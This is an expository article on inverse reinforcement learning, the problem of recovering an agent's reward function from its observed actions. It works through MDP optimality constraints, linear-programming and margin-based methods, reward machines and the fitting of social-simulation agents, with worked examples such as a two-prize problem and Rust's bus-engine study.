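# Recovering a reward function from an agent's observed actions

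## The decision model and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function "given its policy or observed behavior", as Arora and Doshi (2018) define it in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a machine. An observer assumes that the agent acts to collect as much reward as it can over time, and looks for a reward function that would explain its actions. Economists work on nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, and control engineers under the name inverse optimal control. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the economists' methods with the machine-learning ones and find that the two fields have converged on much the same mathematics.

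Recovering a reward function from observed actions reverses the usual calculation, in which someone writes down a reward function and computes the behaviour that earns the most reward. Stating the usual calculation exactly makes the reverse one easier to understand.

### The decision model

The standard model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

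For example, Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. The state is the mileage since the last replacement. A month of driving adds an uncertain number of miles, and a replacement resets the count to zero. The rewards are negative costs. Keeping an engine incurs running costs that grow with mileage, including passengers' annoyance at breakdowns, while replacing it cost about $8,000.

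The discount factor says how much the future counts. A reward t steps away enters today's calculation multiplied by γᵗ, so that at γ = 0.9 a prize ten steps off has about 35% of its face value. A *policy* π gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The *value* of a policy in state s is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy from then on:

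Vπ(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

The best achievable value, written V(s) without a subscript, satisfies a recursion named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It is easiest to read in two lines:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with the sum running over next states s′

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a

The *action value* Q is what the agent gets by taking action a now and behaving optimally afterwards. An optimal policy picks an action with the largest Q in each state. Computing that policy from a given reward is the *forward problem*, also called planning or solving the model.

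One way to solve it is to start with V = 0 everywhere and apply the two lines repeatedly. Each sweep multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ. Cutting the error to a hundredth of its initial size takes up to 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and up to 459 at γ = 0.99. Rawat and Rust note that each sweep takes on the order of |A| × |S|² arithmetic operations for |A| actions and |S| states. This is often manageable for a single reward, but an observer who wants to try thousands of candidate rewards has to repeat the whole computation for each one, and a good part of the research on the inverse problem is about avoiding that repetition.

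If V starts at zero, then after H sweeps it is exactly the best total that an agent can collect in H steps. Stopping the calculation early therefore gives a model of an agent with a limited *planning horizon*. The limit may be a real deadline, in which case the best action depends on how many steps remain. Or the agent may have limited foresight, so that it looks H steps ahead, acts, and then looks H steps ahead again from its new state. Simulated people often plan in this second way, and the observer has to know or assume which H they use.

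### The two-prize example

A problem with two states illustrates most of what follows. In state S, the agent can stop and collect a prize worth a, which ends the episode, or continue to state M with no reward. In M, it can stop and collect a prize worth b or continue and get nothing, and the episode ends either way. Let γ = 0.9, and let the true values be a = 0.5 and b = 1.

We solve the forward problem by working backwards from the end. Nothing comes after M, so the action values there are the immediate rewards, 1 for stopping and 0 for going on, and V(M) = 1. Going on from S gives no immediate reward but reaches M one step later, so its value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

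| State | Action | What follows | Action value Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | stop | collects a, episode ends | 0.5 |
| S | go | moves to M, no reward | 0.9 |
| M | stop | collects b, episode ends | 1 |
| M | go | episode ends, no reward | 0 |

The agent goes at S and stops at M, and the value of starting at S is 0.9.

That behaviour also depends on the agent's planning horizon and discount factor. An agent that plans only one step ahead compares 0.5 with 0 at S and takes the small prize. A far-sighted agent also takes the small prize if its discount factor is below 0.5. An observer therefore has to settle the horizon and the discount factor before inferring anything definite about a and b from the choice at S. The *agent model* is everything the observer assumes about the agent apart from its reward: the states, actions, transitions, discount factor, horizon, and the rule by which the agent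 turns action values into choices. Strictly, the transitions in the model are those the agent believes in. Economists usually equate these beliefs with the true frequencies, an assumption they call rational expectations.

So far the agent has always known which state it was in. If it does not, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent then receives observations that depend probabilistically on the state, and it acts on its *belief state*, the probability distribution over hidden states given everything it has seen and done. Suppose that the prize at M may already be gone, and that the agent at S gives this a probability of 0.5. Going on is now worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45, less than the 0.5 it gets by stopping, so it stops. The Bellman recursion keeps its form with beliefs in place of states, but there are infinitely many possible beliefs, which makes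 planning much harder. The observer must also infer the agent's beliefs, since a record can contain only its actions and perhaps its observations.

### What is given, what is sought and what counts as success

In the inverse problem, the observer has the agent model and one or more records of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T, but does not know the reward. The observer usually fixes a family of rewards r(s, a; θ) and looks for the *reward parameters* θ. In the most common family, the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, which are known and measurable properties of a state or action, and θ holds the weights. The two-prize example has two features, one equal to 1 when the agent stops at S and the other equal to 1 when it stops at M, with weights θ = (a, b).

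Under such a reward, a trajectory's value depends only on its *feature counts*, the discounted sum of each feature over the trajectory. Going and then stopping has feature counts (0, 0.9), so its value is 0 × a + 0.9 × b. Multiplying the same counts by a different θ gives the trajectory's value under a different reward, without going through the trajectory again.

Under the stricter of two definitions of success, θ succeeds if every recorded action aₜ has the largest Q(sₜ, a; θ) of any action available in its state. (One may also require that no other action ties with it.) This definition suits records from an artificial agent that does maximise Q, but it suits people badly. Among the buses that Madison bought in 1975, Rust counted 33 engine replacements, at mileages from about 121,000 to 387,000. No fixed rule based on mileage alone would scatter them so widely. Zurcher evidently knew things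 about particular engines that the data do not contain.

In the looser version, the observer looks for the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable, given the states the agent was in. The choice rule gives every action some probability, typically a higher one for a higher action value, and the observer maximises the product of π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) over the record. If the transitions are known, the observer can leave their probabilities out of the product, because θ does not affect them.

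It also matters whether the observer has the agent's whole policy or only a record of some of its behaviour. A policy specifies an action in every state, while a record covers only the states the agent visited. In the two-prize example the agent passes through both S and M, so one run reveals the entire policy. Had it stopped at S, the record would contain a single action and nothing about M. With random transitions or noisy choices, a finite record reveals even less of the policy because it is only a sample. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave two methods for an observer who knows the full policy and, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* recounts, treated separately the observer who has only sampled trajectories. Real data are nearly always sampled trajectories, so a theorem that assumes a known policy guarantees less in practice than it may seem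 to.

### Why not simply copy the actions?

Imitating an agent is much easier than recovering its reward function. Given enough pairs of states and actions, an observer can fit a policy to them directly, as in any other prediction problem, without assuming that the agent wants anything. Machine-learning researchers call this imitation learning or behavioural cloning. It may be enough if the aim is to reproduce the agent's behaviour in the same circumstances.

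A copied policy can fail when circumstances change. Suppose the policy is "go at S, stop at M" and the road is lengthened so that M lies seven steps from S instead of one. The big prize is now worth 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 at the start, so the true agent would take the 0.5 instead. The copied policy still sets off, and it has no recorded action for the new states along the road. An observer who had recovered a and b would solve the model again with the new transitions and predict that the agent stops at S. Stanford University's *Imitation Learning* lecture notes also criticise cloning for offering no way to understand the behaviour.

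Some methods search for a reward as a step towards learning a policy. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) take this approach and prove that the learned policy will perform nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward function, even though the method may never find that function. This result is useful to someone who wants a capable apprentice, but not enough for someone who wants to know the reward.

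Economists usually do want it, because they want to predict responses to policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily at rates that hardly varied, so past data provide little direct evidence of what a tax cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) recovered buyers' preferences from how Danes owned and traded cars under the high tax, then solved their model again under other taxes. In the model, combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel leaves most citizens better off, raises more revenue from cars and reduces carbon dioxide emissions. These outcomes are computed from the recovered preferences, so they are only as reliable as those preferences.

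In Madison, Rust was more interested in explanation. Nobody had a figure for what a breakdown cost the company in lost goodwill, so Rust set out to infer it, as part of a wider operating cost, from when Zurcher chose to replace engines. Replacing an engine cost about a quarter more in the newer buses than in the 1975 ones, yet Zurcher did it 57,600 miles sooner on average. Rust wrote that the running costs of the newer buses presumably rose faster. Inferring a hidden cost from odd-looking actions is a small example of the inverse problem, and it depends entirely on the premise that Zurcher was minimising costs. Rust defended the premise by noting that Zurcher had over 20 years of experience and a job to keep.

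People who build simulations need rewards for the simulated agents. Pynadath, Rosoff and John, in *Semi-Automated Construction of Decision-Theoretic Models of Human Behavior*, note that policy makers can use a social simulation to try out decisions in advance, but that its value depends on how accurate its agents are. People who train machines also need rewards, but often cannot write down the one they have in mind. Plenty of people can demonstrate how to scramble an egg, for example, but the task has no obvious reward, as chess does (Rawat and Rust take the egg example from Christiano and colleagues, 2017).

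### Origins

The oldest version of the inverse problem comes from control theory. A standard design problem in that field is to find the feedback law that minimises a given cost, where the system's state responds linearly to a control signal and the cost is quadratic in both. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman started with the feedback law instead and asked whether it minimised any cost of this type. His answer was a condition on how the system responds to signals of different frequencies, which engineers could check without knowing a cost. Inverse optimal control therefore began with the question of whether such a cost exists, and the search for a particular one came later.

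Rust came to the problem from economics and statistics. Operations researchers had written extensively about when to replace deteriorating equipment, but nearly all of that work assumed an objective and derived a strategy from it. In a footnote, Rust described the bus paper as solving the "inverse" problem of inferring the objective from states and replacement decisions. The paper used ten years of monthly records on 104 buses. It estimated how mileage accumulates as well as the costs, so it assumed less than the statement above does. It also presented a general method for models that have no closed-form solution.

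About a decade later, Russell (1998) posed the question for machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, a three-page paper for a conference on learning theory. In 2000, Ng and Russell worked it out for MDPs in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, starting with a description of all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They had two uses in mind: finding out what a natural system is optimising, and teaching a machine from demonstrations. The economic and machine-learning literatures were never completely separate, though Rawat and Rust fairly describe their methods as independent in origin. Russell's abstract cites a paper by Rust and one by the economist Thomas Sargent on labour demand, alongside studies of foraging bees and horses' gaits.

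A fourth starting point was multiagent simulation. Builders of decision-theoretic agents have to supply many probabilities and utilities, and are often asked "Where do the numbers come from?" To answer that question, Pynadath and Marsella (2004), in *Fitting and Compilation of Multiagent Models through Piecewise Linear Functions*, presented an algorithm that takes a sequence of actions and generates a reward function under which the agent model would produce that sequence. They intended it for MDPs, POMDPs and teams of agents. It succeeds only if the simulated agent, given the recovered reward, does what the observed agent did.

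## The constraints that optimal actions place on the reward

Suppose that the agent always takes a best action, as the stricter definition of success requires. Every recorded action then gives the observer one inequality for each alternative that the agent passed over:

Q(s, observed action; θ) ≥ Q(s, a; θ) for every other action a available in s.

Q includes all the reward the agent would collect later, and the agent's later choices also depend on θ. The inequalities are easy to use if the observer knows those choices, but they can be very hard to use otherwise.

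### A fully known policy

Take first an observer who knows what the agent does in every state. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, since Ng and Russell's theorem lets the reward depend on the state alone. Let P_π be the matrix whose row s holds the probabilities of the next state when the agent takes its own action π(s). The value of the policy satisfies V_π = R + γP_π V_π, which rearranges to

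V_π = (I − γP_π)^(-1) R,

where I is the identity matrix. There is no maximum in this formula, because the policy has already settled every later choice. That makes V_π a linear function of R.

Now compare π(s) with some alternative a in the same state. Both earn R(s) immediately, so that term cancels, and the discount factor multiplies everything that remains. This leaves the condition that *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proved to be both necessary and sufficient, as The Gradient sets it out:

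(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every alternative action a.

The middle factor equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, and its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when the agent starts in s. Multiplying this matrix by R gives the value of each state. The first factor is the difference between the next-state probabilities under the agent's action and under a. Each row of the condition therefore requires the agent's action to lead, on average, to next states worth at least as much as those that a leads to.

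These inequalities test only single departures, in which the agent takes action a once and then returns to its policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, starts from the more obvious requirement that no other policy has a higher value. With two actions and 30 states, there are about a billion policies to compare but only 30 single departures. Checking the single departures is enough because a policy that none of them can improve is already optimal.

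In the two-prize example the reward depends on the action, so the immediate rewards do not cancel and the condition becomes

r_π − r_a + γ(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) r_π ≥ 0.

Suppose the observer knows that the agent goes at S and stops at M. Starting from S, it visits S once now and M once a step later, which counts as 0.9 of a visit. Its own actions earn 0 at S and b at M, so the two states are worth 0.9b and b. Stopping at S would earn a, and going on at M would earn nothing. The whole condition comes down to two inequalities:

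a ≤ 0.9b and b ≥ 0.

On a plot of a against b, the rewards that pass form a wedge with its tip at the origin, covering about 132 of the 360 degrees, so one run has excluded nearly two thirds of the possible directions for the reward. The wedge contains the true reward, (0.5, 1), but also (−1, 1), under which the small prize is a punishment. The wedge is a cone, meaning that multiplying any reward in it by a positive number gives another reward in it. Its tip is the zero reward, under which every action is as good as every other. Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, point out that the zero reward passes for any policy in any problem, which is why the observer needs a further rule for choosing among rewards.

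### The same constraints from linear programming

Operations researchers reached these constraints from another direction. A linear program minimises or maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities, and computers can solve very large ones. The forward problem can take this form: find the values v with the smallest sum such that

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state s and action a.

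Any v that satisfies the inequalities is at least as high as the optimal value in every state, and minimising the sum gives the optimal value. By duality, the inequality then holds with equality for any action that an optimal policy takes. The inverse problem keeps the same inequalities, adds an equality for each observed action, and treats both r and v as unknown. The problem is still linear in r and v because the observer knows the transitions and the discount factor.

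Chan, Mahmood and Zhu give this derivation in *Inverse Optimization* (2021) and credit it to Erkin and colleagues (2010). Solving the equalities for v gives v = (I − γP_π)^(-1) r_π, and substituting that into the inequalities gives Ng and Russell's condition again. Keeping v as an unknown helps in large problems because the observer never has to invert a matrix and each constraint involves only the few states that one action can reach. Chan and colleagues remark that inverse optimization and inverse reinforcement learning developed in parallel, with little exchange.

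Inverse-optimization methods usually pick the reward closest to a prior guess among those that satisfy the inequalities. Suppose an observer of the two-prize agent guesses that both prizes are worth 1. This contradicts the record, because the agent would then have taken the near prize. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes, the closest reward that satisfies the inequalities is (0.9, 1), which can be found with one linear program. Qiao and Beling instead express the guess as a Gaussian prior and look for the most probable reward that satisfies the inequalities. This is a convex quadratic program, also easy to solve, and it gives about (0.94, 1.05) if the uncertainty about the two prizes is equal and independent. Both methods change the guess only enough to remove the conflict with the record, so both answers lie on the edge of the wedge, where the agent is indifferent at S. A guess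 already inside the wedge is returned unchanged, however wrong it is.

### Why a short record is harder

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats a trajectory as a partial policy. This case differs greatly from that of a full policy, which is optimal under exactly the rewards that satisfy a set of linear constraints.

Suppose the record of the two-prize agent breaks off after it goes at S. Nobody has seen what it does at M. It will do whatever is best there, so M is worth b or 0, whichever is larger, and the observer knows only that

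a ≤ 0.9 · max(b, 0).

The reward (0.9, 1) passes, because the big prize is just large enough to justify the trip. The reward (0, −1) also passes, because the small prize is worthless and the agent can refuse the bad one at M, so it loses nothing by going on. Their midpoint, (0.45, 0), fails, because it offers something at S and nothing at M, so the agent would have stopped. A convex set contains every point on the line between any two of its members, so the set of rewards that pass lacks the convexity that linear programming depends on.

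The set is, however, a union of two convex polyhedra. One contains the rewards with b ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0.9b, which fit an agent that would go on to stop at M. The other contains the rewards with b ≤ 0 and a ≤ 0, which fit an agent that would refuse the prize there. In general, the feasible reward set is a union of such polyhedra, one for each way of filling in the agent's choices at the states it did not visit. With two actions and 30 unvisited states, there are over a billion ways.

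Some short records still give a convex set of rewards. Had the agent stopped at S, the condition would be a ≥ 0.9 · max(b, 0), which means a ≥ 0 and a ≥ 0.9b. That set is convex even though the record doesn't include M, because the observed action must do at least as well as every option in the maximum. The set can become non-convex when the maximum is on the side of the observed action, since only one of its options then has to do at least as well as the rejected action. A trajectory that runs to the end of the episode in a deterministic world gives a convex set, because it shows everything that followed from the agent's choices and so leaves no maximum on that side. With random transitions the set can again be non-convex, because the agent's choice also took into account branches that never occurred.

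The direct approach is to solve one linear program for each way of completing the policy, which works if there are few of them. Pynadath and Marsella's piecewise linear algorithm also divides the problem into linear cases. Another approach is to let the solver choose the completion. In the example, the solver gets an extra unknown v for the value of M, with v ≥ b and v ≥ 0, and a switch z that must be 0 or 1. If z = 1, it must also satisfy v ≤ b, and if z = 0, it must satisfy v ≤ 0. Without these upper limits, it could make v large enough to justify any a. The result is a mixed-integer program. Solvers search over the switch settings and discard whole groups of them when they can, but in the worst case this still takes time exponential in the number of switches. Chan and colleagues describe the general version, in which the observer has part of a decision and wants parameters that make at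 least one completion of it optimal. For linear models, this leads to constraints that multiply unknowns together, which one can convert to mixed-integer form.

Qiao and Beling mention a naive approach, as they call it, that averages the transition probabilities over all actions wherever the agent's choice is unknown. This can exclude the true reward. In the two-prize example, it assumes that the agent is equally likely to take either action at M, which halves the value of going there. The condition at S becomes a ≤ 0.45b, and the true reward (0.5, 1) doesn't satisfy it.

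Ng and Russell's own method for sampled trajectories avoids the problem of unvisited states by comparing whole policies. As The Gradient describes it, the observer estimates the average discounted reward of the agent's runs as a function of the feature weights, and does the same for a list of candidate policies, starting with a random one. A linear program chooses weights that make the agent's estimated reward exceed the candidates' by as much as possible. The observer then finds the optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats. Every round therefore requires a full planning calculation, and lecture slides from Brown University (2024) call the algorithm "not very practical/efficient but still important first step". The method also needs runs long enough to include the rewards the agent was pursuing. An observer who mistook the broken-off record "go" for a complete run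 would count the agent as having collected no prize, and would conclude that both prizes were worth zero or less.

### Choosing one reward by its margin

Even when the policy is fully known, a cone of rewards is consistent with it, and the observer must choose one. Ng and Russell preferred a reward that makes the agent's choices clearly better than the alternatives. In each state, they took the gap between the value of the agent's action and that of the next best action. They maximised the sum of these gaps minus an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. The rewards also need an upper limit, because doubling them all doubles every gap. This problem can be written as a linear program. The L1 penalty tends to set many rewards to exactly zero.

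In the two-prize example, the gaps are 0.9b − a at S and b at M. The observer therefore maximises 1.9b − a − λ(|a| + |b|) over the wedge, with a and b between −1 and 1.

| λ | Chosen (a, b) | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (or anything below 1) | (−1, 1) | the small prize is a punishment |
| 1.5 (or anything between 1 and 1.9) | (0, 1) | the small prize is worthless |
| 2 (or anything above 1.9) | (0, 0) | the agent wants nothing |

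None of these is the true reward, (0.5, 1), and no other λ would produce it. Raising a above zero both narrows the gap at S and increases the penalty, so the rule always assigns zero to the small prize that the agent turned down. On the seven-step road, both nonzero rewards in the table therefore send the agent to M, which is the same mistake the copied policy makes.

Ng and Russell tested their algorithms on simple problems with finite and continuous states. One of their reward functions rewarded only a single state, and their estimates became simpler as they raised the penalty weight λ. A penalty that favours few rewarded states suits such a problem well, so good results there are little evidence that the algorithms would work for an agent that weighs several things against each other.

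Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), whose method IISc also lists under maximum margin, made the required gap depend on how differently an alternative behaves. The demonstrated path must beat a nearly identical path by only a little, but a very different one by a lot. This is sensible for a route planner, where a path that differs in one grid cell is hardly an error. Among the weights that meet these requirements, the method picks those with the smallest sum of squares, and it allows violations with a penalty. The method still does not recover the small prize. Suppose that going on at M counts as one difference from "go, stop" and stopping at S counts as two. If the required gaps are 1 and 2, and no violations are allowed, the smallest weights are a = −1 and b ≈ 1.11.

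A defender of these methods can fairly reply that the margin is meant only to select a reward, not to serve as evidence for it. The agent's actions fit (0.5, 1) and (−1, 1) equally well, so some rule has to choose between them. Whether that choice does harm depends on what the reward is for. Chan and colleagues distinguish estimating a reward from designing one, in which someone sets prices or incentives to make a desired decision the best one. For a designer, every reward in the cone will do, and a wide margin is an advantage.

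A margin also protects against errors in the transition probabilities, which the observer often has to estimate. The reward (0.9, 1) makes going at S exactly as good as stopping. If the road to M is open only 98% of the time, going is worth 0.882 and stopping 0.9, so this reward no longer explains the behaviour, whereas (0, 1) still does. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses how much data an observer needs for the recovered reward to make the policy optimal under the true transitions. Its formulation, a support vector machine with an L1 penalty, did better by this standard in experiments than Ng and Russell's linear program. The guarantee is about the behaviour that the reward produces, so (0, 1) would satisfy it despite being wrong about the small prize.

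Another response is to put off choosing a reward. Following Metelli and colleagues (2021), Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli aim to estimate the whole feasible reward set in *Offline Inverse RL*. This seems to reflect more accurately what the actions show, though anyone who wants to run a simulation or train a machine must eventually pick a reward from the set.

### When the record contradicts itself

All of these rules require the cone to contain a nonzero reward. Suppose an observer has three runs of the two-prize agent: "go, stop", "go, go" and "stop". At M the agent has both stopped and gone on, so both actions must be optimal there, which forces b = 0. It has also done both at S, which forces a = 0.9 × 0 = 0, so only the zero reward is consistent with all three runs.

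A record with far fewer mistakes can also be misleading. If it contains a thousand runs of "go, stop" and one of "stop", the one exception forces a = 0.9b exactly, which shrinks the wedge to a ray that excludes the true reward. The inequalities depend on which actions the agent took but not on how often it took them, so one mistake constrains the reward as much as a thousand deliberate choices.

Rawat and Rust note that in an MDP there is generically only one best action in each state, so an exact maximiser should hardly ever mix its actions, whereas most policies estimated from real data are mixed. In Harold Zurcher's engine replacement data, for example, each mileage at which he replaced some engines and kept others gives an equation instead of an inequality, and a cost function with two or three parameters is unlikely to satisfy dozens of equations at once.

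One remedy is to let the reward break the inequalities but penalise it for doing so. Chan and colleagues describe a loss equal to the shortfall between the value of the observed decision and the best value available, averaged over the record. For linear models, minimising this loss is again a linear program. The observer must first rule out the zero reward, for instance by fixing b = 1, because every decision has zero shortfall under it. For eight runs of "go, stop", one of "stop" and one of "go, go", the smallest average shortfall is 0.09, at a = 0.9. The method now gives a usable answer, but it is the same edge of the wedge as before, and it would be the same if half the runs had stopped at S. A different loss, the distance from the observed decision to the nearest optimal one, has better statistical guarantees, but minimising it is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient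 method that always works.

Researchers are still extending the linear approach. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, adapt Ng and Russell's program to trajectories that are "strongly inconsistent with optimality" by augmenting some of its constraints. They also choose the program's tuning constants automatically, which is useful because λ matters so much in the table above. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) builds a feasible reward set from several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal, and proves that the set shrinks as demonstrators are added. Neither approach uses the frequency of a mistake to infer how much the agent cared, because that requires a model of how mistakes arise.

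### Rewards that depend on history

Some records of an agent's actions look inconsistent only because the observer's states omit information the agent uses. For example, a guard that has to visit rooms A, B, C and D in order might turn one way in a corridor when it has just come from A and the other way when it has just come from B. If the reward could depend only on the guard's position, the observer would have to conclude that the guard was indifferent between the two directions.

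A *reward machine* is a small automaton that lets the reward depend on the agent's history. Its nodes stand for stages of the task, and each label the agent encounters, such as a room's name, determines the next node and the reward. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) recover such machines when the observer sees states and labels but not the rewards or the current node. Their main inference is that if the agent acts differently in the same state after two different label histories, those histories must have led to different nodes.

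Shehab and colleagues assign a true-or-false variable to each possible arrow between nodes and write each such pair of histories as a constraint on these variables. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of logical conditions, then searches for a machine that fits. The search begins with one node and adds another whenever no machine fits, so it ends with the fewest nodes possible. Once the machine's structure is fixed, an ordinary inverse method finds the rewards, treating each pair of state and node as a single state.

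This recovers the true machine up to *policy equivalence*, meaning that the learned machine leads to the same action probabilities in every state after every possible history. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of |S| × u² labels are long enough, where |S| is the number of states and u is an upper bound on the number of nodes. In the proof, two machines run side by side in the same environment. Together they have at most |S| × u² configurations, so any longer history must repeat one, and cutting out the loop gives a shorter history that ends in the same configuration. Any difference in the action probabilities they lead to therefore shows up within that length.

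For the patrol task on a grid of 16 cells, with a machine of four nodes, the bound is 256 labels, but histories of six were enough. The solver took less than a second to find six machines, all of them the true one with its nodes renamed. In a block-stacking task, more than a thousand machines with four nodes fitted the agent's behaviour. The agent earned 1 at every step after stacking the blocks correctly, or 0.2 and then nothing if it passed through a forbidden arrangement on the way. In both cases its later actions did not affect its reward, so it moved at random, and those actions did not reveal which had happened. Limiting the search to three nodes left one machine, apart from renaming, but it has fewer nodes than the true one. Preferring the fewest nodes is also a selection rule, much like preferring the widest margin.

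The theorem assumes that the observer knows the exact action probabilities after every history up to the required length. It also assumes that the agent earns a bonus for randomness and so takes every action some of the time. Shehab and colleagues leave finite records to future work. Finite records are a serious problem in practice, because the action frequencies estimated after two histories will almost always differ a little, and the observer would have to decide which differences are real before running the solver.

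## Fitting agents in social simulations with piecewise linear functions

People who build social simulations often know how an agent should behave before they know what reward function to give it. Someone simulating a school may want the bully to attack a classmate and the teacher to threaten punishment, but not know which reward weights would lead to those actions. Pynadath and Marsella's 2004 algorithm takes the desired actions and finds reward weights that produce them. It uses the optimality inequalities from the last section, applied to an agent that has a handful of reward weights and looks only a few steps ahead.

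Two companion papers give enough detail to reconstruct the calculation. *PsychSim* (Marsella, Pynadath and Read) describes the simulation program of that name and its agents. *Thespian* (Si, Marsella and Pynadath, 2005) gives pseudocode for a version of the fitting algorithm adapted to interactive drama.

### From a script to inequalities

A PsychSim agent describes the world by a vector s of features, such as how powerful each person is and how much one person supports another. Its reward in a state is the weighted sum g·s, so the weights g are the reward parameters, written θ in earlier sections. Each action changes the state by a linear formula, but the formula may depend on the state. For example, an attack might raise a bully's power if he is stronger than his victim and lower it otherwise. A function that uses tests to choose between linear formulas is *piecewise linear*, and each route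 through the tests is a branch.

To value an action, the agent simulates its effect, then the other agents' responses, and so on for N steps. It adds up the reward of every state along the way, without discounting. If the simulated states are s₁, s₂, …, s_N, the value is

g·s₁ + g·s₂ + … + g·s_N = g·(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N).

On any one branch, the bracketed sum is the action's undiscounted feature counts, so the value and the optimality inequalities are both linear in g.

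In an invented example, a bully gives weight g₁ to his own power and weight g₂ to onlookers' laughter, and he looks two steps ahead.

| Action | Features after one step | Features after two steps | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| attack | (0.1, 0.4) | (−0.3, 0.4), because the teacher punishes him | (−0.2, 0.8) |
| wait | (0.15, 0) | (0.15, 0) | (0.3, 0) |

If the script has him attack, the weights must satisfy −0.2g₁ + 0.8g₂ ≥ 0.3g₁, or 0.8g₂ ≥ 0.5g₁. His weight on laughter must therefore be at least 0.625 times his weight on power.

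Suppose the teacher then threatens a harsher punishment, which lowers the sum for attacking to (−0.9, 0.8), and the script has the bully wait. This adds the constraint 0.8g₂ ≤ 1.2g₁, so the ratio of g₂ to g₁ must lie between 0.625 and 1.5. With equal weights, for example, the bully attacks at first and backs off after the threat. The script gives both a lower and an upper limit on the ratio because the bully changes his behaviour partway through. A script in which he attacked every time would give only lower limits.

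Si and colleagues automate these steps. Their program goes through the script, tracking the state, and whenever the character being fitted acts, it adds an inequality for each action the character could have taken instead. (The printed pseudocode updates the state before making the comparison, which is presumably a mistake.) The program combines the inequalities from multiple scripts into one list. Usually many sets of weights satisfy the list, and the author can pick one or let the program choose. If no set does, the author has to change the script or the rules of the simulated world.

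### Branches and compiled policies

If other agents follow known rules, the observer can treat their responses as part of the transitions. The agent's own later actions are harder to handle because they depend on g. An action's value then contains a maximum over these later actions, and the acceptable weights can form a union of several regions, as they did for short records.

Si and colleagues write that the 2004 procedure compiles the policy into "an invertible piecewise linear function of its goals". The function maps weights to actions, and its inverse maps an action to the region of weights that would produce it.

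Compiling avoids repeated simulation. If M₁ and M₂ are the matrices that apply at the first two steps of a branch, then s₁ = M₁s₀ and s₂ = M₂M₁s₀, and the action's value is g·(M₁ + M₂M₁)s₀. The program can compute M₁ + M₂M₁ once and store it. With 20 features, valuing an action in a new state or under new weights then takes a few hundred multiplications and no lookahead. This helps a builder try many weights or run a simulation with many agents.

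The drawback is the number of branches. If an agent has five actions at each step and each action's effect has two branches, a three-step lookahead has up to 10³ = 1,000 combinations and a six-step lookahead has up to a million. Some combinations are contradictory and can be dropped, but the growth is still exponential. Fitting a single script takes less computation than compiling the whole policy because the state is known at each scripted action, which determines the branch that applies. That leaves 5³ = 125 sequences of actions for three steps and 15,625 for six.

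In practice, the lookahead was short. Si and colleagues let each character plan only as far as its next two turns. In Marsella and colleagues' simulations, every agent looks ahead but believes that the others do so very little, so predicting their responses takes little computation. Marsella and colleagues also defend this as realistic, arguing that people reason less deeply about others than about themselves.

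### Bullies, villagers and a greedy wife

The school scenario in Marsella and colleagues has four agents: a bully, a victim, a group of onlookers and a teacher. The bully wants to increase his own power, reduce that of the victim and the teacher, and have the onlookers laugh at the victim. A large weight on reducing the victim's power makes him a sadistic bully, while a large weight on laughter makes him an attention-seeking one.

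A script containing only "attack" cannot distinguish the two bullies, because either may attack. They should react differently if the teacher persuades the onlookers to stop laughing, since only the attention-seeker then loses his main reason to attack. The simulation was meant for trying out such interventions, so a builder who accepts the first weights that fit the script may test them on a bully with the wrong motives.

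Si and colleagues fitted characters for a program that taught soldiers Arabic. The learner plays an American sergeant who enters a village café and has to find the town's senior official. They fitted the characters to two scripts of this scene. In one, the sergeant is polite and the villagers help him. In the other, he omits a courtesy, such as introducing himself, and a young man accuses him. The young man's fitted weights were 1.0 for safety and 0.05 each for being likable and following social norms. An old man's were 0.5 for safety, 0.5 for norms and 0.1 for being likable. With these weights, both reportedly stayed in character when the learner was ruder or more polite than in the scripts, but Si and colleagues give no measurements.

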